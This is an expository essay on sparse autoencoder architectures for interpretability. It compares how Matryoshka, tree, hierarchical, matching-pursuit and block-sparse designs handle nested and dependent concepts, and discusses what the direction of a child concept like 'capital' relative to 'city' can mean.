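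### Nested prefixes

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that general concepts should help to reconstruct activations even without the more specific latents. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several prefixes, for example the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, and larger prefixes up to the whole dictionary. The encoder runs once, and the decoder then reconstructs the activation separately from the active latents in each prefix. The loss adds up the errors of these reconstructions.

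A dictionary with one latent for "city" and one for "capital" shows why this protects parent latents from absorption. The short prefix contains only the "city" latent, the atoms are perpendicular, both strengths are 1, and we again leave out "river". Under full absorption, the "city" latent is inactive on capitals, so the short prefix reconstructs nothing there and has a squared error of 2 on 5% of tokens, or 0.10 on average. If the "city" latent stays active on capitals, the average squared error is only 0.05. An L1 penalty with weight λ, applied to both reconstructions, is about 0.08λ lower under full absorption, so absorption has the lower total loss only if λ is above about 0.6.

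The short prefix also selects one of the possible directions for the child. Suppose the child's latent points along a_c + δa_p, as in the earlier discussion of absorption. The full dictionary reconstructs capitals exactly for every permitted δ. The short prefix lacks the child's contribution, so its error is smallest when that contribution is perpendicular to a_p. The child's latent therefore points along its atom if the two atoms are perpendicular, but ends up 30 degrees away from it if they are 60 degrees apart.

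Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries with 65,536 latents and five prefixes on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 40, these dictionaries had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder. They needed one latent per letter on average, while BatchTopK needed three. However, they explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train.

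### Mixing in the inner levels

A short prefix acts like a narrow autoencoder, so it encourages hedging. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging, and that changing the weights of the levels shifts the balance between the two problems without removing either.

The two-latent example shows how. Let the "city" latent tilt by an angle θ towards "capital", and let the other latent supply whatever is missing on capitals. With the constant vector b fixed at zero, the errors are

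short prefix: 0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

full dictionary: 0.20 sin²θ

If the short prefix has weight w relative to the full dictionary, the total error is smallest when tan 2θ = w/(2 + 2w). The table also gives the best δ under an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, assuming the "city" latent keeps its correct direction and the full dictionary reconstructs every token exactly.

| Weight of the short prefix | Tilt of "city" towards "capital" | Share of "city" absorbed on capitals (δ) |
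|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0° | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 2.9° | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 1.3° | 0.37 |

Hedging in a parent also distorts its children. If the "city" latent contains a little of "capital" and a little of "port", the "capital" latent has to subtract the "port" component, and the "port" latent has to subtract the "capital" component. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tested several designs on a synthetic tree of 20 concepts. Eleven were parents, and three of these had three children each. Standard autoencoders absorbed parents into children. The Matryoshka autoencoder kept the two levels apart but made sibling directions too strongly opposed, which this subtraction could explain.

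Nesting the prefixes doesn't make training reproducible. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the early latents may differ between training runs and between sparsity levels. Wang and colleagues tried to fix this by treating every latent as the end of its own prefix, which puts the latents in a strict order. On synthetic data with 100 atoms in 80 dimensions, their method reached an average similarity to the true atoms of 0.81, compared with 0.50 for a Matryoshka autoencoder with fixed prefixes. On Gemma-2-2B, the most important latents were more consistent between runs, but the average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower.

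Wang and colleagues also prove exact recovery, in the correct order, when the dictionary is unique apart from the order of its atoms. In one step of the proof, they claim that the best solution for all the prefixes together is also best for the full dictionary. The calculation above makes this doubtful in general, because a small tilt lowers the short prefix's error in proportion to θ but raises the full error only in proportion to θ². Even if the theorem holds, it doesn't cover a nested child whose direction isn't unique.

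### Parents that gate their children

Matryoshka training encourages a hierarchy but doesn't record which latent is the parent of which. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) makes these links explicit. It divides the latents into layers and assigns each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. The encoder sets a child to zero whenever its parent is inactive. The loss requires the first layer, the first two layers, and so on, to each reconstruct the activation, much as Matryoshka training does with prefixes. During training, the algorithm periodically moves children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens to parents with a large accumulated error per child.

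Cao and colleagues argue that activation alone is poor evidence of a parent-child relationship. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was, so the political latent looked like a child of the time latent. A latent that is active on a fifth of all tokens can seem to be the parent of many unrelated ones. They therefore add a reconstruction condition, which requires the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the direction of a probe trained to detect the tokens on which the child is active.

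This excludes the political latent, but it could also exclude real parents. In the running example, the probe that separates capitals from all other tokens by the widest margin points along "capital" alone, because other cities also contain "city". The true parent, "city", would have a similarity of zero. A probe based on the difference between the two groups' averages would give it a similarity of 0.62. Whether a pair passes can therefore depend on how one trains the probe.

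On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka autoencoders and reconstructed activations better. More of their parent-child pairs met both conditions, although Cao and colleagues designed the method with these conditions in mind. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time. The main drawback was that many latents never activated, because a child cannot be trained while its parent is inactive. Some pairs still violated the reconstruction condition.

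*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) uses a more rigid hierarchy. It builds on Park and colleagues' finding that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, and that the distinguishing vectors for different breeds lie in a low-dimensional subspace. A top-level TopK autoencoder selects 32 general latents. Each selected latent then passes the activation to its own small autoencoder, which works in a subspace of four or eight dimensions and keeps only one of its 16 or 64 sublatents. The output is the sum of the general latents and the selected sublatents.

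This design assumes that the children of a concept are mutually exclusive. That works for dog breeds but not for "capital" and "port", since a city can be both and only one of the two could be active as a sublatent of "city". A Tree SAE does not have this limit. In both designs, a latent's children can activate only when it does, so they cannot replace it completely. However, a separate latent elsewhere in the dictionary could still learn "capital city" and absorb the parent.

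Gating alone also does not determine the child's direction, because the parent stays active under partial absorption. The layered loss of a Tree SAE again favours a perpendicular child. Muchane and colleagues include a similar term for the top level alone, with a weight of only 0.1.

They trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. The hierarchical version reconstructed activations much better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents, with little extra computation. Part of this gain comes from the extra sublatents. Absorption was lower and grew more slowly with width. They also compared the eight strongest latents at the end of 1,000 English passages and their translations. The English and French sets differed by 8.4 latents on average, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder; sets with no overlap would differ by 16. Many latents remained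 hard to interpret.

### One latent at a time

The designs so far still compute their latents, or at least the top level, in a single pass. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a single pass is guaranteed to find the right atoms only if the atoms are nearly perpendicular. They replace it with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that selects one latent at a time:

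1. Take the dot product of the activation with every decoder direction.
2. Select the latent with the largest result, and use that result as its strength.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution from the activation.
4. Repeat with the remainder.

Suppose "river" and "canal" have similar atoms, (1, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0.6, 0), and "bridge" has the atom (0, 0, 1). A token about a bridge over a river has the activation (1, 0, 0.5). Its dot products with the atoms are 1 for "river", 0.8 for "canal" and 0.5 for "bridge". A single-pass encoder that keeps the two largest dot products would select "river" and "canal", although the text is not about a canal. Matching pursuit selects "river" and subtracts its contribution, which leaves (0, 0, 0.5). The dot product with "canal" is now zero, so the algorithm selects "bridge" and reconstructs the activation exactly.

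An ordinary autoencoder could avoid this mistake by learning encoder directions that differ from the atoms. It can cancel every overlap with three atoms in three dimensions, but not when there are many more atoms than dimensions.

Matching pursuit is less accurate when two similar concepts are both present. If "river" has strength 1 and "canal" 0.5, the algorithm first selects "river" with strength 1.4, then "canal" with only 0.18. If it can only add positive amounts, it stops at these wrong strengths. If it can also subtract, it gradually approaches the true ones.

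*From Flat to Hierarchical* calls the assumption for nested concepts conditional orthogonality, which means that atoms at different levels are perpendicular and atoms at the same level may overlap. The algorithm fits this assumption because, after it selects a latent, the remainder is perpendicular to that latent's direction. If it selects "city" for an input about a capital, it can then learn only the part of "capital" that is perpendicular to "city". If the true atoms are not perpendicular, it makes the same error as the short prefix.

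In tests on synthetic trees, matching pursuit was the only design to recover the relations both between and within levels, as long as siblings did not overlap too much. It also reconstructed activations from four vision models better than standard autoencoders at the same sparsity. An analyst can add more steps after training without making the reconstruction worse, whereas a TopK autoencoder's reconstruction may get worse if k changes. A disadvantage of matching pursuit is that it has to compare the remainder with the dictionary again for every latent it selects.

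The results on a language model are less encouraging. Cao and colleagues found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction on GPT-2 Small but had clearly more absorption and splitting than a TopK autoencoder. This is understandable, because nothing in the algorithm penalises an absorbed latent. When the input is a capital, a latent for "capital city" has a dot product of 1.41 with the activation, while "city" has only 1, so the algorithm selects the absorbed latent, which leaves no residual. For work on text, this result should count for more than success on a tree of 20 concepts.

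### Charging for groups of latents

Two directions with signed strengths can exactly reconstruct a circle, such as the one formed by the days of the week. If only one non-negative latent can be active at a time, a dictionary needs 315 directions, however well chosen, to come within 1% of the radius at every point. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove that when fewer latents may be active than the feature has dimensions, the number of directions needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks. They also show that an L1 penalty favours extra directions within the feature's subspace even when the dictionary already contains a basis for it.

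Block-sparse dictionaries assume that each activation is a sum of points from a few low-dimensional subspaces. The sources within a group, or block, may depend on each other in any way, as in independent subspace analysis. The encoder computes a vector of signed coordinates for each block, keeps the longest vectors, and sets the others to zero. The decoder uses all the coordinates of the remaining blocks, so sparsity limits the number of active blocks but not the number of active directions within them.

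Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structuring Sparsity* why the length is the right quantity to use. Rotating a block's decoder directions and coordinates together changes neither the reconstruction nor the length, so the choice of blocks does not depend on any particular axes. They apply principal component analysis to each block's output to get axes for inspection, which is again a choice by convention.

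On synthetic sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, the three versions of the design recovered between 93% and 97% of each shape's variance from a single block, while a TopK autoencoder recovered about 53% from a single latent. On DINOv3, a vision model, blocks typically used two to four dimensions even when they had 16 available. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block represented curves of every orientation, which earlier work had divided among many curve detectors.

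Dalili and Mahdavi trained a dictionary on GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions and 20 active groups. They compared it with standard designs that had the same number of decoder directions and 120 active latents. The table covers ten concept families, such as weekdays, countries and colours. Member prediction tests whether a unit selected to detect a family also indicates which member is present.

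| Measure | Groups | Best standard design |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption, all main latents below threshold | 8.7% | 21.4% (BatchTopK) |
| Average absorption in concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% (Matryoshka) |
| Member prediction | 86.2% | 68.9% (BatchTopK) |
| Preserved language-model performance | 98.7% | 99.7% (BatchTopK) |
| Accuracy of automatic explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% (Matryoshka) |

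The family comparison favors groups because it scores a whole group of six directions against individual latents. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the groups to two directions, average family absorption rose to 43.4%, almost as high as for the Matryoshka autoencoder. The member prediction test is fairer because every design can use up to six decoder directions. Matryoshka training did not beat BatchTopK on first-letter absorption here, although it had done so by a wide margin on Gemma-2-2B. The model and the number of active latents both differed, so its advantage may depend on the setting.

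### What the guarantee of subspace recovery requires

Dalili and Mahdavi add a penalty on the nuclear norm of each block's reconstruction map, which is its decoder matrix times its encoder matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, so the penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need. Their theorem about this objective is:

Suppose the activations come from a single feature and are spread uniformly over the sphere of radius t in a subspace of dimension d ≥ 2. Suppose also that each block has at least d directions, exactly one block is active per input, and the penalty weight is positive but less than t²/d. Then, at every global minimum of the expected loss, the same block is active for almost all inputs, and its reconstruction map spans exactly the feature's subspace.

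A circle of radius 1 with a penalty weight of 0.1 shows why one block is best. The lowest possible loss is 0.19 with a single block, but 0.33 if one block handles the points nearer the horizontal axis and another handles those nearer the vertical axis. Each half of the circle still extends in both dimensions, so both blocks incur the penalty for spanning a plane.

The theorem does not cover activations that contain several features at once, which is the case that matters in practice. An analyst who already knows the correct blocks can identify the active ones if the subspaces don't overlap too much, but Dalili and Mahdavi leave open whether a trained encoder can identify them too. The theorem also applies to the global minimum, which training may not reach.

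*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that it does. Jerpelea and Ananthram generated data from 128 features in 128 dimensions, half of them straight lines and half curved shapes, with four active per sample. Blocks recovered 77% of the variance on average, whether or not the features were correlated, compared with 36% for individual latents of a standard autoencoder. But some shapes were divided between two nearly perpendicular blocks. Changing the number of blocks did not prevent this, and allowing more active blocks made it worse.

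Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, stops two strongly overlapping blocks from being active together and eventually assigns the shared feature to one of them. On the correlated data, it raised the share of well-recovered curved shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

Blocks can also merge features that should be separate. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in a single three-dimensional block. A standard autoencoder might have recovered each feature's direction, but the block determines only the space they span. A block for "city" and "capital" would likewise discard the direction of "city". Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, but training did not match features to blocks of the right size under any selection rule they tested.

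### Matching designs to kinds of dependence

| Dependence | Most suitable designs | What they leave open or set by convention |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative correlation | a standard autoencoder with enough latents; matching pursuit if the atoms are also similar | nothing in principle, if supports and strengths vary enough |
| Nesting | Matryoshka, Tree SAE, hierarchical SAE | the angle between child and parent |
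| Mutually exclusive children | hierarchical SAE | the angle between child and parent |
| Exact co-occurrence with separately varying strengths | block-sparse | both directions within the plane |
| Linked magnitudes | block-sparse, if one group contains all the linked sources | directions that the supports do not determine |
| A ring or other irreducible group | block-sparse | the axes within the subspace |

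None of these designs can determine the direction of a child concept that never occurs without its parent. Several of them return a child direction perpendicular to the parent's, but they would do so whatever the true angle was. They also cannot separate two concepts that always occur together at equal strength, or determine the directions of colours and shapes when every object has one of each at equal strength.

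## Interpreting a direction that the data leave open

A dictionary with a perpendicular child and one with an absorbed child can reconstruct the same activations exactly, and an analyst might label either child direction "capital". To choose between them, we need to know what the label is supposed to mean and why the data leave the choice open, since better data would sometimes settle it.

### Accidental and conceptual dependence

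Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk through the same window every day. This person could describe the view with a single word, "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree in a field, they would have to combine it with a second invented word, "nosidewalk". Trees and sidewalks are linked only by the accident of this view, and seeing one tree without a sidewalk would end the link. In a corpus without Dutch news, "capital" and "seat of government" are also linked by accident.

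No input can contain a square without a rectangle, because every square is a rectangle, so more text would only repeat combinations of concepts that the analyst has already seen. Whether every capital is a city depends on what "city" means. If it covers every settlement, the implication holds by definition, but if it means a large town, Vaduz is an exception. The network's concept of "city" may match neither definition, so it is worth testing unusual inputs, such as a story about a kingdom whose capital is a single tent. If the activations for such inputs line up along a new direction, that direction is a good candidate for "capital" on its own.

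If no input of this kind exists, collecting more text won't determine the child's direction. The remaining questions are what we want the label to mean and how the network's later layers use the activation.

### Three readings of "capital"

Suppose the average activation is (1, 0) for an ordinary city and (1.5, 1) for a capital. "The direction for capital" could then mean:

- what a capital adds to a city, which is the difference (0.5, 1);
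- the whole of "capital city", which is (1.5, 1);
- the part of "capital city" that is perpendicular to "city", which is (0, 1).

Each of these directions reproduces the average capital if "city" has the right strength, which is 1 for the difference, 0 for the whole and 1.5 for the perpendicular part. But they have different effects in steering, which means changing what the model does by adding a vector to an activation or subtracting one. The first coordinate in the table is the parent's component.

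| Reading | Added to an ordinary city | Subtracted from a capital | Added to a text without a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| difference | (1.5, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| whole | (2.5, 1) | (0, 0) | (1.5, 1) |
| perpendicular part | (1, 1) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 1) |

Only the difference turns an ordinary city into a typical capital when added, and a typical capital into an ordinary city when subtracted. The whole is the right vector to add to a text that mentions no city, but adding it to Lyon gives far too much "city", and subtracting it from Paris removes the city along with the capital. Adding the perpendicular part leaves the "city" component unchanged, so it turns Lyon into a capital with less "city" than real capitals have.

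Existing methods return different readings. A fully absorbed latent gives the whole, Matryoshka training and matching pursuit favour the perpendicular part, and subtracting one average from another gives the difference. The difference depends on the comparison group. Capitals are larger than most cities and appear more often in political news, so comparing them with all other cities would add some of the "large" and "government" directions to the difference.

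If the average capital were (1, 1), the difference and the perpendicular part would be the same vector. The best-known argument about nested concepts in language models implies that the two are the same.

### The argument for perpendicular refinements

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model, where it chooses the next word. Each word in the vocabulary has a vector, and the log-odds between two words equal the dot product of the final activation with the difference between their vectors.

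This step doesn't determine any angles. Applying an invertible matrix to all the word vectors and a compensating matrix to the activations can change the angles, but it leaves every probability the same. "Perpendicular" therefore has a meaning only after one chooses an inner product, the rule for computing dot products. This choice can make any candidate for the child perpendicular to the parent. For example, under the rule u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ − ½(u₁v₂ + u₂v₁), the difference (0.5, 1) is perpendicular to "city", and (0, 1) is not.

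*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2023) introduces a "causal inner product" that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, such as whether a word is male or female and whether it is English or French. The paper estimates this inner product by whitening the word vectors, which means rescaling them so that their variance across the vocabulary is equal in every direction.

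They then define what a vector for "animal" must do. Adding it to an activation must raise the probability of animal words relative to other words without changing the odds between different animals. The vector must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word, so "cat" and "dog" count equally as animals. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with all other words is zero.

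Their theorem about hierarchies follows from this definition. The vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" separates mammals from other animals. Adding "animal" must not affect that contrast, and under the causal inner product this means that the two vectors are perpendicular:

"animal" ⊥ ("mammal" − "animal")

In a longer chain of nested concepts, each refinement is also perpendicular to the one before it. The vector for "mammal" includes both the vector for "animal" and the refinement that distinguishes mammals from other animals.

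Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B with 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet. They estimated a vector for each group and computed the cosine similarity between each parent's vector and its child's refinement. The similarities were close to zero, and the results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar. Without the whitening, the similarities were not close to zero.

### Discovery or convention

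High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular vectors, so a cosine similarity near zero needs a control. Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random group and found values far from zero, but subtraction alone can produce such values. If the child's vector c and the random group's vector r are perpendicular and of equal length, the cosine similarity between c − r and r is −0.71. The control therefore shows that a child and its real parent share a component, but not that the shared component reflects meaning.

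The averages of nested groups of words share a component even when the groups are meaningless. Suppose "dog", "sandwich", "France" and "diamond" have perpendicular unit vectors. The average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the average of the first two is (½, ½, 0, 0). Subtracting the four-word average from the two-word average gives (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is perpendicular to the four-word average. Whitening pushes word vectors towards being perpendicular, and would make them exactly perpendicular if there were at least as many dimensions as words.

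The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made this objection to an earlier version of the paper. It reports the same geometry for made-up categories (one includes "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly") and for word vectors from an untrained model. It also reports that words for joy look unrelated to their opposite, "sadness". Park replied that the plot had not used an estimated vector for "joy". With an estimated vector, the cosine similarity between "joy" and "sadness" was 0.22, and the similarity between "sadness" and their difference was 0.68, which is far from perpendicular.

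Park agreed that the paper had lacked baselines, and added a more informative one. Park and colleagues first shuffled the vectors among the words, which makes every group random but keeps the nesting. The refinements were still perpendicular. Park and colleagues then estimated each group from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The cosine similarity stayed near zero with the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 with the shuffled ones. This drop is close to what one would expect, since perpendicular word vectors give −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words.

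The split samples do provide evidence about the model, namely that mammals have about as much of the "animal" direction in the whitened space as other animals do. This could have been false. In the example, capitals have 1.5 times as much "city" as other cities. But it doesn't follow that the difference is the atom for "mammal". Park and colleagues recommend that sparse autoencoders represent "animal" and the refinements instead of "animal", "mammal" and "bird", because the refinements are easier to separate and "equally interpretable". If both descriptions are equally interpretable, the choice between them is a convention, though it may be a good one.

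The result is also limited to the final layer, because whitening needs the word vectors. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern at every layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 between parent and child and about zero between the parent and the refinement. The paper represents each concept by the average of its members. If a parent's members are just those of its children, the children's refinements, weighted by each child's number of members, add up to zero. The weighted average of their dot products with the parent is then zero whatever the geometry is, so an average near zero is weak evidence for the pattern.

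*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the pattern. Nava and Wyart confirm that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in text. They prove that in word2vec, an older method that computes word vectors from such co-occurrences, the main axes separate broad branches, such as animals and plants, before finer ones. The word vectors of Gemma 2B show the same order. Approximately perpendicular refinements can therefore arise from word statistics, without a mechanism in the model that handles hierarchies. In their idealized theory, the contrasts between birds and fish and between flowers and trees are equally strong, so the statistics determine only the plane that contains both contrasts, not their individual directions within it.

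### How networks arrange related concepts

So far we have treated the atoms as given and asked whether an analyst can recover them. But a network learns its atoms from the same correlated data, so dependence between concepts may also change the atoms.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Some features were always active together, though their strengths varied separately, and others were never active together.

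| Relation | Room in the network | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Always active together | two pairs in two dimensions | perpendicular within each pair |
| Always active together | three pairs in two dimensions | side by side within each pair |
| Always active together, and often active | three pairs in two dimensions | each pair merges into one direction, (a + b)/√2 |
| Never active together | two pairs in two dimensions | opposite within each pair |

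Merging began when features were active on more than about 5% of inputs, and all three pairs had merged by the time that share reached about 25%. In a larger network with two sets of ten features in ten dimensions, the directions within each set were nearly perpendicular, and the two sets overlapped.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used more realistic correlations. They trained small networks to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the networks had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is also common in training language models.

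Overlap between related words can help a network reconstruct them, as "December" does for "Christmas". "Beatles" was almost impossible to reconstruct on its own but much easier in context, because the band members' surnames also help. The direction for "Beatles" alone is therefore weak evidence of how the network represents the word in a normal passage.

A nested pair falls between the cases in the table, because the parent is often active without the child. If the network has enough dimensions, the atom for "capital" might be perpendicular to the atom for "city". If dimensions are scarce, it could point partly towards "city", since the overlap does little harm when "city" is always active alongside "capital". A perpendicular direction for "capital" would then be wrong, even assuming that the network has atoms. Language models have many more concepts than dimensions, so I would not assume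 perpendicular atoms without further evidence.

In a toy network, an experimenter can find the atom by switching on the input for "capital" alone, even if this never happened in training. This isn't possible in a language model, because "capital" has no input of its own. The closest substitute is to change the activation directly.

### What interventions can decide

Suppose the later layers measure "city" as the first coordinate minus half of the second. An ordinary city at (1, 0) and a capital at (1.5, 1) both measure 1, so the model treats them equally as cities. Adding the difference (0.5, 1) leaves this measurement unchanged, adding the perpendicular part (0, 1) lowers it by 0.5, and adding the whole capital vector (1.5, 1) raises it by 1. If the later layers use only the first coordinate, adding the perpendicular part leaves the measurement unchanged, while adding the difference raises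 it by 0.5. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by steering with each vector and asking the model whether a place is a city.

This gives "what makes a city a capital without changing whether it is a city" a testable meaning. It would also justify choosing one inner product over another, because the one that made (0.5, 1) perpendicular to "city" matches the first way of measuring.

Published interventions don't yet settle how to interpret a direction that the data leave open. Park and colleagues added the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the standard deviation of the reptile–mammal change was 1.22, so many individual pairs did change. More importantly, each change at the final layer is the dot product of the added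 vector with a difference between word vectors, so the experiment measures the same geometry again.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, intervened in earlier layers. In the prompt "Paris is part of", for example, they subtracted a vector for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and added one for "part of Germany". With Llama 3.1 8B, such edits made the new parent more probable than the old one in 67% of cases for locations and 35% for research topics. These vectors affect the model's answers, but if both contain the same amount of "country" or "Europe", the shared part cancels in the swap, just as an arbitrary vector cancelled between two colours. A successful swap therefore doesn't show how much of the common parent belongs in either vector.

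The ablation on "short" and the steering experiment by Zhang and colleagues both found directions that affect the output, but neither shows how to divide the shared component between parent and child.

Even an ideal experiment might not give a single answer. One part of the network might use "city" to choose a preposition and another to recall a population. Each could measure "city" differently, so a different direction for "capital" would be neutral for each. An experiment also can't determine whether a neutral direction is preferable, because that depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to introduce a capital into a text about farming needs a direction that includes "city" as well as what distinguishes capitals from other cities.

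### Atoms, subspaces or useful descriptions

Three positions on what a dictionary is trying to find run through this literature, and the nested pair is a hard case for each.

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that atoms exist. Their theorem about exact dictionaries implies strong pressure towards the true atoms if these occur in rich enough combinations. They compare this with natural languages, which developed separately but nearly all have words for "river", "sky" and "red". They also trained dictionaries on five different collections of text, and between 26% and 59% of the features in one dictionary had a match in another. Principal component analysis mostly gave no matches, and never more than 15%. Dictionaries trained on different text would be unlikely to match this often unless their features reflected something in the model.

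This argument is weaker for the nested pair because it depends on inputs like the tree in the field. "Capital" never applies without "city", so a word for the whole can describe the same texts as a word for only the part that "capital" adds. Natural languages often name the whole. "Puppy" includes "dog", and English has no common word for just the part that a puppy adds. The case for atoms is therefore good for "city" and for the set of tokens on which "capital" is active, but it doesn't extend to the direction of "capital".

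Others treat subspaces as the real units. The circles for days and months are good evidence for this view, since no single direction in them means much. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) argues more generally that treating related features as independent directions loses information about how they relate. Prieto and colleagues tested this causally in a small network that learned the relative positions of American cities. Keeping only the two dimensions that encode a city's coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those two lowered it to 22%.

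A plane is too coarse to describe the nested pair, because it discards the direction of "city". A line inside a plane would be more accurate. For "Food", "Potatoes" and "Hash browns", the description would be a line inside a plane inside a three-dimensional space. Mathematicians call such a nested sequence of subspaces a flag. None of the block-sparse designs discussed earlier returns a flag, although an analyst could construct one from a block and a list of which concepts imply which.

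The third position is that there is no canonical set of units and we should judge a dictionary by how well it serves its purpose. Leask and colleagues' finding that no single width gives a complete list of concepts supports this position, which also handles the open direction most easily. Someone who wants to turn Lyon into a capital should use the difference, and someone who wants to remove capital cities from a text should use the whole. For detecting capitals, the choice doesn't matter, because a latent can be active on exactly the right tokens under all three readings.

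Some dictionaries are still better than others. A monitor for cities that relies on an absorbed "city" latent will miss every capital, and the tokens about Lyon have the same direction whatever the dictionary is used for. Usefulness also has to be judged on a specific task. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that dictionaries whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A dictionary could therefore do well on those evaluations and still be useless for finding or changing the model's representation of capitals.
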